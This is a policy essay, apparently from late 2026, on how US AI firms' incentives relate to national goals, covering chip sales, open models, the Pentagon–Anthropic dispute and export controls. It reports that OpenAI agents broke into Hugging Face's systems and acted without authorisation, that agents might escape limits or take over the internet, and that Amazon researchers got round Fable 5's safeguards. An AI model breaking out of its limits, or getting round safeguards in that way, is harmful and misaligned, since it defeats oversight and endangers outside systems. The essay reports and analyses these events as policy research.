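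They also found that American officials in the 1980s applied the word "strategic" too broadly. In 1986 the government labelled the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. In their view, the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were making the United States less dependent on Japan for some types of tool. Banning Chinese open models could similarly leave American start-ups more dependent on a few American companies. The machine-tool industry was too scattered to lobby well, and national security worries drove the policy, so officials can make this mistake without pressure from companies.

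American companies had earlier used the Chinese threat to argue for fewer rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and thinks it survives partly because it suits companies that prefer freedom to accountability. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, make a related criticism of a 2024 article in which Sam Altman described a choice between an American-led AI future and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". They propose publicly owned data centres and models, alongside rules like those for public utilities. Altman's choice also leaves out an American lead in AI with several strong competitors and strict rules.

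### How fast to go

The chief executives who sell frontier models began asking for a slower pace in late summer 2026. In July, agents running on an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites that incident and early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

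Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026), he proposed that companies admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, that frontier developers coordinate on safety standards and limit unchecked development, and that countries cooperate on the risks. He said he wasn't asking anyone to halt training. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella also signalled support.

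Coordination matters here for the same reason as in the security example. Suppose slowing down would save a company $60 million in accidents and lawsuits. It would cost the company $100 million if competitors carried on, because customers would leave, but only $40 million if everyone slowed. The company would then slow down only as part of an agreement. Amodei argued in his essay that voluntary action by one company would not be enough.

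David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, disagreed. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes his reply that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. He also pointed out that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability. Sacks thought that much of the harm already fell on the company, so it had enough reason to slow down alone.

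OpenAI's conduct partly supports him. After the DNS incident in September, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and internal use of its most advanced models, without waiting for anyone. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later. But that is under 5% of the eight-month lead CAISI measured in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, so the pause put little of the lead over China at risk. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that some of the harm had already fallen on outsiders.

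President Trump applied the competitive argument to countries. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, and "whoever wins AI wins". He called the companies' fears a hoax during a live phone call with Huang, who also thinks the risks are overblown. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The question about motives is fair, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both about to sell shares, and investors in such companies usually want to hear about faster progress.

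If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the American lead would shrink. Abiri argues that the lead is too short to be worth sacrificing safety for, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models falling from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The size of the gap depends on the measure, and CAISI's tests gave a larger one. Even a short lead can matter if companies keep renewing it. A slowdown might also shrink the lead less than Trump assumed, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if new ones came out later. Nobody knows how much of the lost lead this would make up.

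Trump accepted some forms of cooperation. He and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and he signed a voluntary accord with American AI companies a few days later.

### Whose national goals?

The three public disputes put the same companies on different sides, and each choice would serve one national goal at some risk to another.

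| Choice | Goal it may serve | Goal it may harm | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell H200 chips to China | Keep Chinese buyers on American technology | Limit Chinese developers' computing power | Nvidia | Anthropic |
| Restrict Chinese open models | Less copying, fewer hidden weaknesses | Cheap AI for American start-ups | OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly | Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta |
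| Slow frontier development | Fewer dangerous accidents | Keep the lead over China | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Head of Nvidia |

Trump allowed the chip sales, his administration backed away from restricting open models, and he refused a slowdown. If the president's choices define the national interest, Nvidia served it best of the companies in the table, but if the country's main goal is to keep computing power away from China, Nvidia was probably among the worst.

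Other parts of the government disagreed with the president and with each other. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* lists members of both parties who wanted action on AI's dangers. Among the Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz discussed legislation on "catastrophic risks", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress. In November the Treasury and State departments helped write the new chip curbs, and days later Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they had "a very special relationship". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* cites an economist who thinks Beijing attributes the curbs to divisions within the administration. Officials had shelved several measures against Chinese models in 2025 because they feared harming American innovation.

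Disagreement like this affects whether the security upgrade is worth its cost. An official who believes that a stolen model would change the military balance may accept that the upgrade is worth $200 million to the rest of the country. Another, who expects open models to match the stolen one within months, may put that benefit at $30 million. The upgrade would then save $90 million in total and cost $100 million, so the company would be right to refuse it. The two officials would disagree about whether the company had let the country down. Anyone who says that a company's incentives conflict with national goals therefore has to name the goal and say how much it is worth.

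### Where the interests coincide

Company and national interests coincide whenever the company's own gain from a step covers the cost. If the security upgrade had cost $50 million, the company would have bought it without a subsidy or an order, and the rest of the country would have received its $200 million benefit for free. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, built defences against distillation for their own sake, and these reportedly slowed Chinese developers too. Companies and government also agree that more electricity and more chip factories are needed, which even Nvidia and Anthropic can both support.

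The most important shared interest may be better and cheaper models. An American developer that loses customers to a Chinese one wants to win them back, and that would serve most versions of the national interest. But this incentive depends on customers being free to leave. If Washington had banned Chinese open models in August, OpenAI would have had less reason to keep Luna at a fifth of its old price.

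## How governments draw companies along with money, contracts and agreements

A government that wants a company to spend more on security, or to sell less to a rival country, doesn't always need a law. It can pay the company, offer something the company needs, or simply ask. Officials in China have often tried to steer companies in these ways, and research on their successes and failures helps explain when it works.

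### When a state can steer companies

Companies do most of the world's trading and investing, so a state that wants to use trade for strategic ends has to work through them. *Economic Statecraft with Chinese Characteristics* (Norris, 2010) treats this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party depends on another whose aims may differ and whose work it can't fully observe. Norris studied China's dealings with Taiwan, search for raw materials and sovereign wealth funds, and developed the work into a book, *Chinese Economic Statecraft* (2016).

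His theory gives five conditions that affect how much control a state has over companies. It has more control when the company would gain from doing what the state wants, and when officials agree among themselves, because a company can play divided officials off against each other. It also has more control over companies it owns, finances or appoints managers to, and when it has more money, experienced staff and knowledge than the company does. The last condition is the number of companies. Officials struggle to watch hundreds of firms, but one or two very large ones can refuse because the state has nobody else to turn to, so control is easiest with a handful, up to about five or six.

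Zhang, a political scientist who reviewed the book, describes the number of companies and the unity of the state as the two main factors and the other three as mediating. The table shows how all five apply to the United States.

| Condition | Washington and its AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compatible goals | Shared on electricity and better models; often opposed on chip sales and some military uses |
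| Number of companies | About half a dozen frontier developers |
| Unity of the state | Departments, Congress and the states often disagree |
| Reporting lines | Private owners and managers, mostly private money |
| Relative resources | Companies have more money and AI expertise; the state has secret intelligence |

Washington's only clear advantage is its number of companies. Its worst problem may be disunity among American authorities, since a company can satisfy one and still be in trouble with the others. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, congressional committees, state legislators and state attorneys general among the bodies pursuing AI companies separately.

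Norris's conditions would therefore imply weak government control, but AI companies went along with several government requests in 2026. The companies need export licences and permits from the same officials who make the requests, which gives Washington more influence than its budget or shareholdings would suggest.

Norris also describes a trade-off between control and wealth. A state that directs its companies closely can use them more easily, but he assumes that its economy will grow more slowly, leaving it less wealth to direct over time. The United States has mostly chosen wealth, while China, still partly state-directed when Norris wrote, had a good deal of both wealth and control.

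### The Navy's request to General Electric

In 1919 the British Marconi company wanted to buy 24 Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance radio transmitters of the time, for more than $3 million. Only General Electric made them. Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and American naval officers feared it would control intercontinental radio as well. The Navy had no clear legal power to forbid the sale, and a bill to give it control of American radio had failed in Congress a few months earlier.

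In April Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper asked General Electric's executives not to sell and suggested that they set up an American radio company instead. General Electric bought out Marconi's American subsidiary and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October. Foreigners could own no more than 20% of the shares, and a naval officer attended board meetings without a vote.

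The Navy could easily tell that its request had worked, because General Electric dropped a sale it had been negotiating and the country got a radio company of its own. Few steps by AI companies in 2025 or 2026 pass the counterfactual test as clearly. The government was divided, since the Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, preferred public ownership and never approved the agreement his officers had drafted. General Electric went along because the officers had offered it a better business than the order it gave up.

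Vacuum-tube transmitters made the alternator obsolete within a few years. Hugh Aitken's history of early radio, *The Continuous Wave* (1985), describes the later agreements in which RCA, General Electric, AT&T and Westinghouse shared their patents. Officials had wanted RCA as a national champion, but other officials then tried to undo its market power. The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the arrangement in 1930, and two years later General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up their stakes in RCA.

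### Defence contracts

In June 2025, the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI, the first of four with a $200 million ceiling. It set aside only about $2 million at signing and could stop long before reaching the ceiling, so the ceiling was not much of a commitment. The contract was an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids many of the usual purchasing rules and can take months instead of years to sign.

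A $200 million military contract mostly changes what the armed forces can use. It is unlikely to change what a frontier developer builds, because the company earns and spends far more elsewhere. The exception would be a tool with no civilian buyers, such as a version of a model that runs on classified networks.

The terms of a government contract can matter more than the money. One of the orders that accompanied the AI Action Plan requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). A company that wants federal customers may find it cheaper to adjust its main model than to maintain a separate one, and the rule would then affect everyone who uses that model. But officials would need an agreed test of neutrality to tell whether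 a model complied.

Companies also set terms. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. By early May the Pentagon had expanded its classified-network agreements with eight other vendors, according to *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand* on the aggregator Particle.news. Norris's account would suggest that a government with several suppliers could do without one of them.

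The time between a model's public release and when a military unit can use it for classified work is a better sign of success than the number or value of contracts, which is a poor one.

### Tax relief, permits and power

In July 2025 Congress made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including servers, from their taxable profits in the year they start using it. Under the ordinary schedule they would spread the deduction over six tax years.

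Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers and pays tax at 21%. It saves $210 million in tax under either the immediate deduction or the ordinary schedule, but the ordinary schedule gives it only $42 million of that in the first year. If the company discounts later savings at 8% a year, the six yearly savings under the ordinary schedule are worth about $184 million at the time of purchase. The immediate deduction is therefore worth about $26 million more, or 2.6% of the price of the servers.

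Few companies would build a data centre for a 2.6% saving. The extra $168 million of cash in the first year is more useful, particularly for cloud companies that have used up their free cash flow on building. A loss-making AI developer has no tax bill to reduce, so it benefits only if its cloud supplier passes on some of the saving.

The relief reaches companies quickly, but its effect is hard to measure. It covered equipment bought after 19 January 2025, nearly six months before the president signed the law, so some of the money went to companies for purchases they had already made. To tell whether the rest led to more purchases, the Treasury would have to estimate what companies would have bought without the relief.

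A state tax break can attract investment to the state without adding much to the national total. Virginia exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax, and its legislature's audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not otherwise have come to the state. The gain for the United States could be close to zero if the same companies would have built in Ohio or Texas instead.

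Permits can affect companies more than tax does, because a company waiting for power can't always get it sooner by spending more. Another of the July 2025 orders speeds up federal approval of data centres. It covers projects that involve at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and opens federal land to them. White House officials expected the plan's policies to take effect over the following 6 to 12 months, according to Akin.

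A faster permit helps only if the permit was the last thing holding up the site. Suppose a federal review takes 12 months and a grid connection takes 48, and both start at the same time. Halving the review would save no time. Cutting the wait for the grid by a quarter would save a year, but utilities and state regulators mostly control that wait. The best measure of the scheme is how soon its servers get power compared with those at similar sites outside it. The number of permits issued is a poor measure because it would rise even if every site were still waiting for the grid.

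### Public shares in companies

According to Norris, owning part of a company should give a government more direct access to its managers. The closest recent example is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take just under 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using federal awards it had made but not yet paid out. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

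Intel received money quickly, but the government gained little control over the company. Intel told investors that the deal removed the project milestones attached to its earlier grants. Officials thus gave up their most practical way of checking whether the money produced factories. Intel's share price can't replace the milestones, because it also rises and falls with the whole industry.

Puresource News, an unattributed news digest, mentions that Trump was interested in discussing stakes in major AI companies with their leaders, which is far short of a commitment to buy any. A 10% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would cost $100 billion, more than three times what the Pentagon requested for its own AI data centres and supercomputers. If the shares came with the same terms as Intel's, the government would be only a passive shareholder.

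### Sematech and joint research

Competitors that agree on what to share, or how fast to work, risk an antitrust suit. A 1984 American law reduces this risk for joint research. It requires courts to weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and partners that notify the government within 90 days owe only actual damages if they lose a case, rather than triple damages. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors.

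Legal protection removes an obstacle to sharing information but gives companies no reason to share it. To judge whether the protection had worked, a government could check whether competitors had begun to exchange information they used to keep private, such as records of the accounts behind suspected distillation.

In 1987, after Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in chips, the United States began funding its chipmakers as well as protecting them. Fourteen of them, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded Sematech, a joint research centre. The federal government paid about $100 million a year and the members matched it. Sematech later focused on American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, which all its members needed.

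Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, describe two ways that Sematech, a research centre shared by American chip companies, could change its members' research spending. Membership might commit companies to research they would otherwise neglect because its benefits leak to competitors, in which case their total spending should rise. Or it might let them share the results of work that each had been duplicating, and spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies and found that Sematech had lowered its members' research spending by about $300 million a year.

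Spending could have fallen even if Sematech worked, because 14 companies that stop running the same experiment separately can learn as much for less. But the fall weakens the case for the subsidy, since companies that save money by sharing research have a reason to pay for the centre themselves. Sematech carried on without federal funds after 1996. The comparison is rough because the members included most of the industry's largest firms, and spending at smaller firms may have been changing differently anyway.

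Admirers of Sematech often credit it with helping American companies regain the largest share of the world chip market in the early 1990s. Japan's economic slump, Korean competition in memory chips and Intel's success with microprocessors probably contributed at least as much. An AI version of Sematech would be just as hard to judge from the country's lead alone. Officials would need a record of how much each member spent, and on what, before joining.

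### Early access to new models

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements. CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, and developers supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can better judge what a model could do if misused. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's director had only recently taken over from a former Anthropic researcher, who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

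Trump signed an order on 2 June that set up a second arrangement, focused on the hacking ability of AI models. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown why that ability mattered. R&D World (2026) reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software flaws for about 50 partner organisations, and that Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, directed officials to write a secret test of hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered". Developers could then voluntarily give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. One clause bars the use of this section of the order to create a compulsory licence.

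An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump called off the first signing because he didn't want to slow innovation, and the version he later signed was friendlier to business (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

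The difference between a 30-day and a 90-day review is large because these companies release models so often. R&D World cites a tracker that puts the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 90-day review would have lasted longer than that gap. A 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of it, though developers can do their own testing at the same time.

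A review could delay a company's response to a foreign model, much as the government's request in June delayed GPT-5.6. It wouldn't affect price cuts, the quickest commercial response, because they don't involve a new model.

### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by the start of August, roughly on the order's schedule, and decided not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework covers closed models, which companies submit voluntarily, and explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted. A source told Axios that the arrangement relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't care about.

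Leaving released open models out of the review is practical, since nobody can recall them, but closed American models then go through a review that Kimi K3 did not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points to a disadvantage for American competitors. Large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, and a smaller company can't prepare for a review if it hasn't seen the rules.

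By September OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and Sam Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews make models safer. Officials could tell by counting the software flaws that defenders fixed during the 30 days.

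There is better evidence that government requests influence companies. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The British had tested Astra before its release. If this becomes normal, Washington will get an early look at new models but lose an ally's help in testing them.

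*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) goes a little too far in calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, because no law stops a company from releasing a model without a review. But the June export controls on Anthropic's models gave companies good reason to fear refusing one. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and it was unclear whether it barred companies from sharing models with other governments.

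### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign.

According to Crowell & Moring, the companies promised four layers of checks. They would monitor models in training and in use for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team would make sure the monitoring worked, an outside auditor would assess it, and a committee of independent directors would oversee both. The accord says only that legislation may make sense "over time".

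President Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from similar companies in 2023. The new accord is more specific about who checks whom, but the companies still write the standards, and they agreed to meet regularly to do so. The accord doesn't protect them from antitrust suits, even though plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Officials who want competitors to set standards together would do better to give them that protection first.

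In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. The practices are also voluntary, but an auditor could check a company against them, and they provide some of the material for common standards.

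On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, administration officials met the companies and set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will monitor its models. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same day.

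The accord's deadlines let people check whether companies are keeping their promises. It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but harder to verify whether the auditor finds anything or whether anyone outside the company hears about it. The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress with many of the same principles, could make some of the checks compulsory. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, led by senior officials from four agencies, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, just after the companies' last deadline.

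## How governments order, restrict or punish companies

The White House accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, but US law gives officials much stronger powers. In 2026 they blacklisted Anthropic as a military supplier, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it, and later barred foreigners from using its newest models. Anthropic is one of the few companies whose models the United States would need in order to answer a Chinese advance.

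### What American law allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. For example, the Pentagon could get a manufacturer's next batch of servers ahead of customers who ordered earlier. A company may refuse if it doesn't supply the product, or if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, but deliberately disobeying is a crime. The act also lets the government finance new production and demand information. In October 2023 President Biden cited it in an order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

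Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals, and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. That December Congress moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Palmer, an Alabama congressman, proposed extending it to 2031 in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Unless Congress renews the act again, the president can't place new priority orders after September 2026. Orders already placed stay binding through a lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A few provisions never expire, including the antitrust defence for voluntary agreements.

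Export controls can work faster. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no published rule. Under the "deemed export" principle, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, though a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

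Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, and they define the risk differently. The older one, section 3252 of the military code, concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a national security system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage, unwanted functions or manipulation by "any person".

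Taking over a company would be the extreme case. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A year earlier, President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president would therefore probably need a new law to take over an AI developer, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report, puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion in its November 2026 share offering, some fifty times what the Pentagon requested for its AI Arsenal. After a takeover, the government would own the weights and the contracts for computing power, but the engineers could resign.

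### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put it on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance.

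Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing these limits and can't directly see how the military uses Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms already allowed the Pentagon to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

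Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he designated Anthropic under both supply-chain laws.

Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March in two courts, in California and Washington, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the section 3252 designation was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the Pentagon had abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic might have a hidden way into the deployed model. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract immediately after the ban, which would have been unlikely if they had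 really feared sabotage. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under the 2018 law in May. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, reports that Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing. The other two judges outvoted her on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority did not think the law required bad intent, and that it was enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation. Their evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation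 would breach its terms.

The refusals look weaker in Lin's account. She describes a 2025 incident, apparently the same one, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. But the majority's broader worry doesn't depend on that incident. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. A commander who plans around a tool has good reason not to want its supplier to keep that control.

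The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The Washington majority attributed the designation to the refused contract term, not to Anthropic's public statements. That seems a good explanation for cancelling the company's contracts, but it doesn't explain why a firm that makes trucks for the Army should have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Lin's explanation fits that requirement better.

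Both rulings stand for now. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Contractors have to remove them only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law designed for hostile foreigners to cover any contractor. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, and the court had not decided by late November.

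On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two restrictions in Lin's account. Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

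Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the day before Michael spoke, its shares began trading after a record offering that raised $81.3 billion. The designation was a costly punishment, but it didn't cripple the company or change the two restrictions.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defence against hackers.

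Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon raised its concerns with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. On Friday 12 June a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. According to NDTV Profit (2026), the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

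Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the Amazon report showed anything dangerous. When the company tested weaker models on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order did not protect anyone from the reported technique, because an attacker could get the same help from a Chinese model that Commerce had no power to switch off. Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, though the government and Amazon took part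 in the wider review.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety. A trick that gets only those requests through may therefore reveal nothing harmful, whereas a "universal" one would give access to a whole class of dangerous abilities.

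Officials had no agreed way to tell the two apart within three days. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that scores a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added ability. If the government had had such a scale in June, it might have asked for a fix and left the models on.

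The order's legal basis was also uncertain. A customer in Berlin who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but the model's weights do not move. Commerce had earlier advised that selling computing power was not an export, and selling a model's answers looks rather similar. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and warns that developers may now have to determine their users' nationality.

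Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A letter to one company, with no published standard, falls short of that. Anthropic complied and the government withdrew the order within three weeks, so the legal questions remain open. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

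The White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI then began a limited preview while Fable 5 was still off. OpenAI said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". No order or law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor.

### Time lost and harm avoided

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, warned that restricting the best American models would undercut the strategy of winning the AI race by encouraging innovation. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* adds that the government could limit how fast American developers move while their Chinese rivals face no such limit. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that AI had progressed rapidly because developers constantly overtook one another.

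The loss of time was small. Fable 5 was off the market for eighteen days, about 7% of the eight-month lead that CAISI measured in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, and a company can keep developing its next model while the current one is unavailable. Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access, which may have slowed its research, but Chinese developers couldn't copy Fable 5's answers while nobody could use it. For sellers and buyers of American AI, the lasting harm may be lost trust, since foreign ministries will remember June 2026 when they choose a supplier. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said that the administration's readiness to remove the best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly" defeated its own programme for exporting American AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

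The counterargument is that an unsafe release also harms the country. An attacker with Mythos's ability to find software flaws could damage American banks or hospitals, and OpenAI's agents showed that the danger was real when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

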